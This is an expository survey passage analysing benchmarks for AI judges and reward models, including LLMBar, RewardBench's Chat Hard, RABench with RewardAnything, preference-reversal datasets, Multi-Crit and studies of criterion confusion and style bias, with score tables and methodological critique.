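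The March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 84.7% on Negation, and the June 2023 version scored 20.3%. The researchers had filtered this set against ChatGPT too, which may partly explain the lower score. Still, a 64-point gap between versions three months apart is a reason to include the version date when reporting a ChatGPT score.

The arithmetic sets ask for the sum of two-digit numbers, in base 9 in one set and in base 10 in the other. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 75 + 48 is 134 rather than 123. In each pair, one answer correctly works out the sum in base 9, and the other uses base-10 arithmetic while claiming to follow the instruction. GPT-4 scored 63.9% when the instruction asked for base 10 and 21.3% when it asked for base 9, so it chose the base-10 answer more often when that was wrong (79% of verdicts) than when it was right (64%). ChatGPT scored 50.0% on both sets, and its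 verdicts on the two orderings of a pair never agreed, so it was choosing by position alone.

GPT-4 failed here mostly because it did not detect which answer broke the instruction. The researchers had selected sums that GPT-4 solved in base 9 only after seeing 16 worked examples. When they had GPT-4 write a checklist and reference answer before judging, its base-9 accuracy rose to 93.5%, so it could apply the instruction once it had done the sum.

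### LLMBar inside RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) included LLMBar in a larger benchmark for reward models, which led to many more models being tested on it. The benchmark's Chat Hard category has 456 pairs, made up of all 419 from LLMBar and 37 from MT-Bench in which one answer is rated 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. Every pair has equal weight and only 70% come from LLMBar's Adversarial set, so a model usually scores higher on Chat Hard than on that set alone.

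RewardBench's Chat category pairs strong answers with clearly weaker ones, and many reward models scored above 95% on it in 2024. On Chat Hard, the best model that Lambert and colleagues tested scored 76.8%, and several scored below 50%. The overall score does not show how much results differ between subsets.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
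| ArmoRM 8B | 96.9% | 76.8% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| Starling-RM 34B | 96.9% | 57.2% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 57.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 71.7% |

Starling's 57.2% averages excellent results on ordinary pairs with poor ones on Neighbor, where it strongly prefers the wrong answer. The average alone could be mistaken for weak but above-chance judgment.

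Qwen has the opposite profile. It is a chat model trained with DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model, and its score for an answer depends on how much training raised that answer's probability. It beat ArmoRM by 16 points on Neighbor but did barely better than chance on the easy Chat pairs, where the more polished answer is usually right. A mild preference for plain or short answers would produce this pattern, since the right answer is also the shorter one in pairs like the cube and Catalonia examples.

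### Scores since 2024

The best reward models now score above 90% on Chat Hard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists published scores of 91.4% for the 2024 model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 87.1% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. In July 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported 97.8% on RewardBench as a whole for its best model, which has only 8 billion parameters. The overall score is now a plain average of four category scores (averaging the older Skywork model's scores gives its overall 93.8%), so the new model must have scored at least 91% on Chat Hard, even if it scored 100% on the other three categories. Two experts judging a sample of Adversarial pairs agreed on 95% of them, so there is little room for higher scores.

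*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls RewardBench as a whole "no longer relevant" for the top reward models, partly because scores exceed 95%. AIMS, a Stanford database, also lists the benchmark as saturated in its *RewardBench* entry. The same models score much lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* also objects that GPT-4 decided the gold label for some Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's choices. This probably refers to the 37 MT-Bench pairs, since Zeng and colleagues checked LLMBar's labels by hand. If so, it affects 8% of the category and cannot explain a rise from 77% to 91%. Training data is a bigger worry, because the Chat Hard pairs have been public since 2023 and later preference datasets may contain them or close variants.

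General models used as judges scored lower than the specialised reward models of the same period. In the 2026 collection, GPT-4o scored 76.1% on Chat Hard and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.0%. Scores vary by a few points with the setup, and *RevisEval* (2024) measured 79.2% for GPT-4o. It also measured 60.1% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The judges compared in *M-Prometheus* (2025), a paper on a family of open multilingual judges, scored between 43% and 73%.

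The original Adversarial set is still difficult for small trained judges in late 2026. *VERA* (2026), a method that periodically updates such judges, raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 59.6% to 65.0% and a 14-billion-parameter one from 57.1% to 70.2%. Both improved scores use LLMBar's own averaging method, so they can be compared with GPT-4's 73.1% from 2023, and both are lower. Papers such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also still include a column of Chat Hard results.

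Scores on either set are hard to find for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. I guess most of them would score near the ceiling, given how much they have improved on other tasks since GPT-4o.

### The criterion stays the same

LLMBar and Chat Hard use the same criterion for every pair, which is whether the answer follows the instruction. In the notation S(P, Q, X), the prompt Q changes from pair to pair while the criterion P is fixed. Most users would want their instructions followed even if nobody stated that as a criterion, so a reward model can do well with a better generic preference g(Q, X), one that gives more weight to the question and less to polish. The scalar models on RewardBench receive only the prompt and an answer, with no criterion, and the best of them still exceed 90%.

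With the plain prompt, AI judges choose the better answer for an instruction without being told that following the instruction matters more than detail or tone. When Zeng and colleagues added this rule, GPT-4's Adversarial score rose from 73.1% to 80.8%, so some of its errors came from giving detail or tone too much weight.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives five open-weight judges the same LLMBar pairs under a standard rubric, a strict one that treats any material error as grounds for rejection, and one that has the judge check the evidence before choosing. All three rubrics should favour the same answer in each pair, so comparing the verdicts tests whether they stay the same when the rubric's wording changes, not whether the judge used the rubric.

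LLMBar excludes pairs like the short and long answers about cut apples. Both answers do what the user asked, so neither is objectively better until someone states a preference for brevity or detail.

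## Ranking answers by a written principle

RABench, which Yu and colleagues presented in June 2025, changes the criterion from case to case. Each case has a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, and the model has to rank the answers by how well they follow the principle. The principles cover things users differ on, such as tone and layout, so a model should no longer be able to score well just by noticing whether an answer responds to the question.

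### Building the rankings

Yu and colleagues put together 200 principles by hand and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Information the answer should contain | Prefer detailed answers with relevant examples |
| Structure | Organisation and layout | Prefer a clear, well-organised flow of information |
| Tone | Attitude and emotion | Prefer an encouraging and helpful tone |
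| Logic | Reasoning and the order of steps | Prefer coherent thinking |
| Style | Choice of language | Prefer clear, concise language without jargon |

They used 50 of the principles for the benchmark and kept the other 150 to train their own model. The prompts come from RewardBench and cover chat, code, math and safety. They discarded RewardBench's answers and labels, which reflect its own standard, and had ten language models write new answers, using a system prompt to instruct each model to follow the principle. The models listed in the paper range from a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, so some were probably much more capable than others.

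Four AI judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principle and ranked the whole list. A program merged the four results. In each judge's ranking, it looked for the longest sequence of answers whose order at least three judges' scores supported, counting equal scores as support. It kept the longest of these sequences and added the remaining answers at the bottom.

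For example, suppose all four judges rank answer A above C and C above D, but two rank B second and the other two rank it last. The program keeps the order A, C, D and puts B last, even though the judges were evenly split on B. This is one reason to treat the gold labels with caution.

Two people checked each merged ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the ones that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, about 20 for each principle. They contain 31,806 pairs of answers, or about 32 per ranking. A list of ten answers would give 45 pairs, so the average ranking seems to have eight or nine answers. Yu and colleagues do not explain what happened to the missing answers.

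### RewardAnything

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything-8B, a generative reward model based on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. It judges answers listwise. In a single call, it reads the principle, the prompt and all the answers, writes its reasoning, and returns a ranking and a score from 1 to 5 for each answer.

Its training method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 20 evaluations of the same case, a program grades each one, and training makes the evaluations with above-average grades more likely. The grade is

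$$r = 0.15\, r_f + 0.85\, r_a$$

where r_f measures whether the output is complete, readable by a program and consistent with itself, and r_a measures how close it comes to the gold scores and ranking. Large mistakes cost more than small ones. If the gold scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, swapping A and B lowers the grade more than swapping B and C.

The training set has about 4,000 cases, with different prompts and principles from the benchmark's. Its labels come from a similar process of merging AI judges' verdicts, but without the benchmark's human check.

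### What the models scored

RABench's main measure is the share of pairs that a model puts in the gold order. Yu and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which equals twice this accuracy minus one when there are no ties or missing verdicts. The last column shows the accuracy implied by tau, (1 + τ)/2.

| Model | Accuracy | Kendall's tau | Accuracy implied by tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 0.65 | 82.5% |
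| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% | 0.65 | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 0.61 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 0.60 | 80.1% |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 71.4% | 0.43 | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 0.53 | 76.5% |
| GRM 3B (scalar) | 64.8% | 0.30 | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 0.31 | 65.5% |
| Skywork 8B (scalar) | 63.0% | 0.26 | 63.0% |

GPT-4.1 and RewardAnything are effectively tied, since one leads on accuracy and the other leads very slightly on tau. That is a good result for RewardAnything, which has only 8 billion parameters. But both models had an advantage, because GPT-4.1 was one of the judges that helped produce the gold labels, and RewardAnything was trained on labels made in much the same way.

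The two accuracy columns differ by about a point or less for most models, but by 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for Qwen3-8B. Some of these two models' outputs may have contained ties or no usable ranking, which would lower accuracy if those pairs counted as wrong. Gemini's score of 36.6% on RM-Bench's math questions fits this explanation, since a score so far below chance is implausible for such a strong model unless something went wrong with its output. Yu and colleagues also limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of Qwen's reasoning before it reached a verdict.

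If so, Gemini probably ranks answers about as well as DeepSeek-V3. The benefit of RewardAnything's training also looks smaller. Its accuracy is 10.6 points higher than that of Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, but the tau values imply a gap of only about 6 points. The rest of the gain may come from learning to produce a complete and valid ranking.

### How much depends on the principle

FsfairX, a scalar reward model based on Llama 3, matched Qwen3-8B on accuracy but scored clearly lower on tau. It scored 82.6% on the safety prompts, less than two points below the best model.

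FsfairX ordered 71.4% of the RABench pairs correctly, but the interpretation of this result depends on whether it received the principles. Yu and colleagues gave every reward model a principle as a system prompt when testing on RM-Bench, but they do not state whether they did the same for the scalar models on RABench. If FsfairX did not receive the principles, a generic preference is enough to reach this score. If it did, a model with no special training in following principles did as well on this measure as a general model that can reason about them. GPT-4.1 Nano did receive the principles and scored only 64.3%.

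The version of RewardAnything trained and run without principles is a better-documented baseline. It scored 67.4% and the full model scored 81.9%, which gives the corrected score of 0.44 calculated earlier. The corrected score varies by type of prompt.

| Prompts | With principles | Without principles | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.6% | 71.4% | 0.36 |
| Code | 81.9% | 57.5% | 0.57 |
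| Safety | 84.4% | 75.6% | 0.36 |
| Math | 79.6% | 68.2% | 0.36 |
| All | 81.9% | 67.4% | 0.44 |

The principle matters most for code, where the version without principles did only slightly better than guessing. That version may have ranked programs mainly by whether they looked correct, while many of the principles concern the explanation around the program. For the other prompts, supplying the principle closed only about a third of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

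RewardAnything's overall corrected score of 0.44 could be too high, because the baseline should come from the best criterion-blind model available. If FsfairX was criterion-blind, the baseline is 71.4% and the corrected score falls to 0.37.

It could also be too low, because a model that ranks a whole list may be able to infer the missing principle. If eight of nine answers to a question about tax returns contain jokes, someone probably asked for jokes. The version without principles could have used such clues to reward the funniest answer, and so partly followed a criterion it had inferred. A scalar model cannot compare the answers in this way.

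### Why the principle is often unnecessary

The main cause is probably that Yu and colleagues collected answers from writers who were all trying to follow the same principle. Suppose the principle is "prefer concise answers" and the question is how to keep cut apples from going brown. GPT-4.1 replies "Toss them in lemon juice." A one-billion-parameter model also aims for a short answer, but repeats itself and recommends leaving the apples in the sun. The first answer is both more concise and better in general, so a judge that isn't given the principle will choose it too. Such a judge might wrongly choose a polished 200-word answer, but the set is unlikely to contain one because every answer was meant to be concise.

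The link between quality and adherence does not have to be close to produce the observed baseline. If a generic score and the gold score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.52 gives 67.4%, the accuracy of the version without principles, and 0.62 gives FsfairX's 71.4%. These correlations are rough because real scores from 1 to 5 are not normally distributed. Still, a moderate tendency for better writers to comply better would be enough to produce these accuracies.

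The content of the principles may also contribute. The five examples in the table of categories ask for relevant examples, good organisation, a helpful tone, coherent thinking and clear language, which most readers want anyway. If this were the main cause, scalar models should find the logic principles easy, since hardly anyone prefers incoherent answers, but logic was the hardest category for all three of them, with accuracies from 61.1% to 68.0%. This result makes the difference in the writers' ability the more convincing explanation, although the differences between categories are mostly small and a scalar model may struggle to recognise good reasoning even when it favours it.

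### The case for the benchmark

Yu and colleagues argue on their project page that earlier benchmarks measure only how well a reward model fits one fixed preference. RABench tests a much wider range of standards than LLMBar. None of its 50 principles appeared in RewardAnything's training, so the model could not have learned a separate response to each one. However, the training and test principles come from the same hand-made collection, so RABench tests the model on new principles that are similar in kind to those it was trained on.

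Supplying the principles also produced a large gain of 14.5 points. That is about 4,600 more pairs in the right order, too many to attribute to chance. Since the two versions had the same starting model and training method, the most natural explanation is that RewardAnything uses the principle when it ranks.

Yu and colleagues also found that giving a model principles is not enough by itself. When they used the same data, including the principles, for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished evaluations, accuracy was only 62.3%. That is below both the 67.4% of the version that never saw a principle and the 71.3% of Qwen3-8B before any of this training. They suspect that the fine-tuned model memorised its examples. Without written reasoning before its answer, the full model's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.9%, so much of its advantage depends on that reasoning.

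These results are good evidence that a written principle can improve a reward model's rankings. They are weaker evidence about how the model ranks answers when the principle conflicts with a strong generic preference, because the average does not separate those pairs from the rest. A model could get most of its 14.5 points by using the principle to choose between answers it would otherwise score similarly, and still choose the more impressive answer whenever the conflict was sharp.

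### Isolating the ability

The project page also describes a stricter standard, under which the ranking of the same answers to the same prompt should change when the principle changes from "be concise" to "be detailed". RABench does not apply this standard because it pairs each list of answers with only one principle, the one the answers' writers were trying to follow.

One remedy would be to pool answers written for different principles and rank the pool under each principle in turn. For the apples, half the writers could aim for brevity and half for detail. Let t be Kendall's tau between the two gold rankings of the pool. The share of pairs with the same order in both is (1 + t)/2, and a judge that ignores the principle can get these right both times. On the other pairs it is right once and wrong once. Its average accuracy over the two rankings can therefore be at most

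$$\frac{1+t}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{3+t}{4}$$

The limit is 50% if the rankings are exact opposites (t = −1) and 75% if they are unrelated (t = 0). Researchers could compute this limit from the gold labels before testing any model, and choose principles that keep it low.

Having one model write all the answers would remove differences in ability between writers. RM-Bench similarly takes the right and wrong answers in each pair from the same model. The writer could receive the principle for only some of its answers, so that they vary in how closely they follow it but stay about equally fluent.

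Besides running the finished model without a principle, researchers could reuse the same answers and pair each list with a principle from an unrelated case. A model that follows its principle should then agree much less with the original gold ranking. If its accuracy stayed near 67%, most of that accuracy would come from judging generic quality. The same comparison would show whether the scalar models use a principle in their input at all.

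### A human-labelled alternative

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a benchmark labeled by people. The labels cover seven kinds of judgment, including whether an answer is accurate, clear, relevant and free of repetition. A pair of answers entered the benchmark only if three annotators agreed about each answer and only one of the two met the principle, which resulted in 487 pairs.

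PrincipleBench uses human labels, but a model can still score well on it without seeing the principle. An ordinary scalar reward model scored 89.5% this way, and a scalar model that Wang and colleagues had trained to use the principle scored 91.6%, so the corrected score is only 0.2. The principles are again qualities that almost everyone wants, and a model with only a generic preference usually favours the answer that has them.

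RewardAnything scored 73.5% on the same pairs. This number is not directly comparable with the scalar scores, because Wang and colleagues used position-consistent accuracy for generative models that compare answers. This measure counts a pair as correct only if the model chooses the right answer in both orders. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything chose correctly in 77.1% of cases when the right answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, an average of 71.1%, but it was right in both orders only 62.6% of the time. The stricter measure therefore lowered its score by 8.5 points. Adding the same amount to its PrincipleBench score would bring it to 82%, still below the model that never sees the principle.

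### Availability and later scores

RABench does not seem to be public. Wang and colleagues noted in September 2025 that it had not yet been released. In April 2026 the project page described the benchmark but offered no download, and in June 2026 the page for Yu and colleagues' paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, linked to two models but no dataset. WisdomShell has published the reward model's weights as *RewardAnything-8B-v1*.

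No other team appears to have published RABench scores, so there are none for the frontier models of 2026. RewardAnything scores 81.9% on RABench and 86.4% on RM-Bench in the paper, but 89.7% and 92.3% on the page for Yu and colleagues' software package. The page does not explain the difference, but its citation still has X's in place of the paper's number, so its figures may come from a draft. The paper's figures are better to use because the paper describes the test and breaks down the results by type of prompt.

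## Reversing or reordering the criteria for the same pair of answers

In a reversal pair, the prompt and the two answers stay fixed while the criterion changes, and the verdict should change with it. RABench does not apply this stricter standard.

### One pair under two criteria

The pineapple essay mentioned earlier comes from Reasonable Preference Reversal, the dataset that Pitis and colleagues built for this test. Answer A lists the vitamin C, manganese and fibre in pineapple and credits Sam Panopoulos with creating Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B describes how the topping increases sales and widens the market for pizza restaurants. The user asked for five paragraphs, but both answers are a single introductory paragraph, so neither follows the instruction better. Answer A should win when the criterion is verified facts about nutrition and history, and Answer B should win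 when it is the economic impact on the food industry.

A simple model shows what the judge has to do. Let Δg be A's lead over B when the judge has no criterion, and let c(P) be the change in that lead when the judge receives criterion P. The lead becomes

$$L(P) = \Delta g + c(P)$$

Suppose a judge scores answer A half a point above answer B when it is given no criterion. The first criterion favours A, the second favours B, and each shifts the gap by two points towards the answer it favours. A then leads by 2.5 points under the first criterion and trails by 1.5 under the second, so both verdicts are right. If A starts three points ahead, the same shifts leave it ahead by 5 points and 1 point, so the second verdict is wrong. The criteria shift the scores equally in both cases, but switching between them reverses the verdict only in the first.

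Real judges may not simply add the two influences, but the model still suggests caution in interpreting the results. A judge that fails to reverse its verdict may have used the criterion but given it too little weight. And when a judge has little preference between the answers to begin with, even a weak influence from the criterion can reverse the verdict.

### Building the reversals

Pitis and colleagues started from 42,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after removing prompts with an explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two answers, with each criterion clearly favouring a different answer. The instructions required two high-quality answers and two criteria that a fair number of people might adopt.

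Pitis and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo check its own proposals, warning it that most would be invalid and telling it to reject anything doubtful. About 32,000 pairs passed. For each criterion in these pairs, the model wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implies the criterion without stating it. In the pineapple example, one scenario describes a student writing for a nutrition class and the other a student preparing for a business competition. After a further check, the researchers dropped every pair in which either half had failed. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

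To validate the labels, the researchers judged 100 cases with a stated criterion and 100 with a scenario, without seeing the labels. They agreed with the label in 97% of the criterion cases and 95% of the scenario cases. People who had not designed the dataset might agree a little less often.

### Accuracy with and without the criterion

| Model | No criterion | Stated criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
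| Mistral CARM 7B (scalar, trained on reversals) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| UltraRM 13B (scalar) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM 7B (scalar) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 50.3% | 79.9% | 67.5% |

Without a criterion, every model scored close to 50%, so the models could infer almost nothing about the label from the answers alone. Stating the criterion raised accuracy by 30 to 47 points. On RABench, by comparison, supplying the principles added 14.5 points to a baseline of 67.4%.

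UltraRM and Mistral RM reached about 87% when the criterion was part of the prompt, which is surprising because both are scalar reward models trained on ordinary preference data. One likely explanation is that ordinary reward models learn to favour answers that fit the prompt, and an answer about sales fits a prompt that mentions economic impact. A model could get the pineapple pair right this way without checking whether any of the nutritional facts were true.

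All the figures are for single verdicts, and they seem to come from one randomly chosen criterion per pair. If both criteria had been tested, a scalar model that saw neither would have scored exactly 50%, but UltraRM scored 52.3%. The share of pairs that a model would get right under both criteria is therefore unknown, but it is at least 2A − 1, where A is the single-verdict accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo, this minimum is about 80% with stated criteria and 50% with scenarios. Ties may have lowered its accuracy, since it gave whole-number scores and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random.

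Prometheus-2 did worst, although it was trained specifically to apply criteria. Its training data may be the reason. On Preference Bench, a test set from the same project, it scored 95.0% without the criterion and 95.1% with it. The criteria there rarely affect which answer is better, so a model can learn to score well without using them.

A training experiment supports this explanation. Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM on 40,000 examples from Preference Bench's companion training set, and separately on about 34,000 examples that included the reversals. They tested both versions on Multifaceted Bench, another team's set of 918 pairs in which the criterion also matters. The original model scored 67.9%. Training on Preference Bench's companion set lowered this to 64.1%, while training that included reversals raised it to 78.7%. Both training sets included criteria, but only the second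 had many examples in which the criterion decided the winner.

### When generic preference is strong

These pairs are easy to judge because of the instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions required two high-quality answers, which keeps Δg small, so a model that responds only weakly to the criterion can still reverse its verdict. They also ruled out directly opposed criteria, such as concision and detail, and criteria about the level of detail or simplicity, which excludes the conflicts over length on which reward models often fail. After training on reversals, even a reward model with 2 billion parameters scored 96.8% with stated criteria, up from 76.1%.

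Pitis and colleagues ran a harsher test on 1,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They told each judge that they were looking for bad examples and that it should give poor answers higher ratings. A judge that followed this instruction would reverse all its usual verdicts, so one that usually agreed with 77% of the human votes would now agree with 23%.

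| Model | Usual agreement | Agreement if fully reversed | Agreement when told to prefer bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 77.1% | 22.9% | 71.9% |
| Mistral CARM 7B | 77.2% | 22.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 28.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 22.2% | 35.2% |

UltraRM moved only a tenth of the way to a full reversal. Mistral CARM, which had scored 98.5% on the synthetic pairs, moved about half of the way, and the two larger general models moved about three quarters. Few developers would use this criterion in practice, but the test shows that a model can score almost perfectly on mild reversals and still often keep its usual verdict when the criterion opposes a strong preference.

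Pitis and colleagues also tried a criterion that called for nonsense answers and random ratings, and counted 50% agreement as ideal. This result is harder to interpret because the two demands conflict (a judge that prefers nonsense isn't rating at random) and because GPT-4 Turbo could reach 50% by giving every answer the same score and leaving the choice to the tie-break.

### Conflicts in answers that models wrote normally

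One objection to synthetic reversals is that real conflicts are subtler. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected conflicts from answers that were not written to fit opposing criteria. Eleven models wrote the answers, and each prompt includes an image. Some tasks are open-ended, such as describing a photograph, and others require reasoning, such as solving a maths problem with a diagram.

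Nine doctoral students in computer science compared the answers on one criterion at a time. The criteria for open-ended tasks were completeness, visual grounding, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. Those for reasoning included logic, exploration of alternatives and concision. Three students judged each case, and Xiong and colleagues kept a label only if all three agreed or if two agreed and the third called it a tie. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 labels. In 315 prompts, at least two criteria favour different answers, which gives 782 pairs of conflicting criteria that can each be used as a reversal pair.

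The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicts in which a judge gives the right verdict on both criteria. Trade-off sensitivity is more lenient, because a prompt succeeds if the judge's verdicts differ for at least one pair of conflicting criteria, even if both verdicts are wrong. On the open-ended tasks, some of the 25 models scored as follows.

| Judge | Single verdicts right | Both conflicting verdicts right | Trade-off sensitivity |
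|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 44.9% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 38.5% | 62.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1% | 33.7% | 64.1% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 8.4% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 17.3% | 36.1% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | about 75% |

The last figure in the table is my estimate. If a prompt has K labelled criteria, independent coin flips give the same verdict on all of them with probability 2^(1−K), so they differ somewhere with probability

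$$1 - 2^{1-K}$$

This is 75% for three criteria, and the open-ended prompts have 3.3 on average. Every model scored below that level, so high sensitivity alone doesn't show that a judge follows the criteria, but low sensitivity means that it usually picks the same answer whatever the criterion.

UnifiedReward, which is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on overall preferences, is the clearest case. It was nearly as accurate as the base model on single verdicts, but got both conflicting verdicts right only half as often. It chose the same answer under every conflicting criterion on more than 80% of the prompts. Two other judges based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better than the base model on open-ended conflicts and worse on reasoning conflicts, so the harm from this kind of training varies.

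Models did better on the reasoning tasks, where o4-mini got 65.8% of conflicts right and GPT-4o 55.2%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these tasks are more objective. They also stress a third measure, the share of prompts on which a judge is right about every criterion, which is 32.8% for o4-mini on open-ended tasks. Its accuracy on individual criteria explains most of this low score. If a judge is right 69.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three verdicts right in 34% of cases.

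GPT-4 Turbo would get at least about 80% of the synthetic pairs right under both criteria, while no model exceeded 45% on Multi-Crit's open-ended conflicts. This gap supports the objection somewhat, but Multi-Crit also adds images, and its labels depend on finer distinctions. Some of the errors may also come from criteria on which people disagree. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.72 on open-ended tasks, which corresponds to roughly 85% agreement. A person who matched each label independently at that rate would get both verdicts right about 72% of the time, still far above the best model's score.

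Multi-Crit may even understate the problem. Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs when three strong judges all preferred the same answer overall, and they mostly kept pairs of similar length. Both steps remove pairs in which generic preference would be strong. Real conflicts include such pairs, so neither the synthetic pairs nor Multi-Crit covers the hardest cases. A judge that fails synthetic reversals does not reliably follow criteria, but these reversals are best used as a minimum requirement, with harder tests for judges that pass.

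### Judges that mix up criteria

A verdict can fail to reverse because the judge mixes parts of one criterion into its assessment of another. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of mixing when GPT-3.5 scored summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. GPT-3.5's four scores correlated with one another much more strongly than human scores did. In some cases, its scores for one criterion matched human scores for a different criterion better than human scores for the same criterion. Its explanations of fluency scores also referred to other qualities.

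High correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria are not enough to show that it confuses the criteria. Random error lowers the correlations between human scores, so a judge with less random error than humans could show higher correlations while keeping the criteria apart. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the texts being judged. They defined 11 criteria, drawing on about 300 earlier papers, and designed 18 kinds of damage, each intended to affect one criterion and any broader criterion that contains it.

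One original text is a short summary in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and will call Brian after work to discuss it. Adding spelling mistakes should lower its score for grammar, and also for fluency, which includes grammar. It should not lower the score for informativeness. Changing the last sentence so that Josh will not call Brian contradicts the source but leaves the grammar intact. For criterion i and damage j, the average drop in score is

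$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[M(x_k,c_i) - M(p_j(x_k),c_i)\right]$$

where M is the judge's score, x_k is an original text and p_j(x_k) is its damaged version. The drop should be clear for affected criteria and zero for the rest. Hu and colleagues applied this test to 1,000 texts and found confusion between criteria even in GPT-4.

Unlike a preference reversal, this design keeps the criterion fixed and changes the answer. It can reveal errors that a reversal would miss. For example, a judge could choose correctly under both criteria in the pineapple example and still take points off the economic answer for a spelling mistake. However, it is hard to damage one quality of an answer without affecting another. Deleting a sentence from a summary makes it less informative but can also make it less coherent. Hu and colleagues therefore had people check the expected effects.

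### Unranked lists of criteria

Many judge prompts list several criteria and ask for one overall verdict. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied how judges combine the criteria. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The researchers modified the benchmark's prompt so that the judge gave a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as an overall preference. The prompt did not rank the five criteria.

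Feuer and colleagues then compared the scores across models. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The researchers conclude that judges give style and completeness extra weight. That is plausible, but the correlations could have other explanations. A judge might choose an answer first and then rate its style higher, the kind of confusion Hu and colleagues describe. Safety scores were also nearly the same for most models, so they could not explain much of the difference in overall scores.

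Changing the answers gives more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues altered their top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and used GPT-4o-mini to judge them.

| Change to the answers | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive, with plainer words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A wrong fact lowered the score far less than a sarcastic tone did. Sarcasm affects a whole answer and is easy to notice, but the judge may have missed the one false statement. If so, the small penalty reflects poor detection rather than a low weight on correctness. The compressed answers are clearer evidence that conciseness had little weight, although they may also have lost some useful detail.

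None of these results shows that a judge broke a stated rule, because the prompts did not rank the criteria. Feuer and colleagues' results show roughly how a judge weighted the criteria without a ranking. A test of whether a judge follows the user's weights has to state those weights in the prompt.

### Criteria in order of priority

The simplest way to settle a conflict between criteria is to rank them. The judge compares the answers on the first criterion, moves to the second only if they tie, and continues until one answer wins. Yu and colleagues tried several rankings of length and correctness with RewardAnything on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the right answer is short and the wrong one is long and detailed.

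| Principle | Answer it favours | Ideal score against RM-Bench's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Long and wrong | 0% |
| Length first, then correctness | Long and wrong | 0% |
| Length and correctness equally | Unclear | No fixed value |
| Correctness first, then length | Short and correct | 100% |
| Correctness only | Short and correct | 100% |

As with the length-only principle discussed earlier, the score should fall when length is the first criterion. A score of 20%, for example, would mean that the model followed the instruction and chose the long answer in 80% of cases.

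RewardAnything scored 82.5% when correctness was the only criterion and 81.6% when correctness came first and length second. These scores should be almost equal, because each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, so length is never needed to break a tie. They show that the model usually applies the first criterion, but not whether it applies the second. Some of the remaining errors probably come from failing to recognise which answer is correct.

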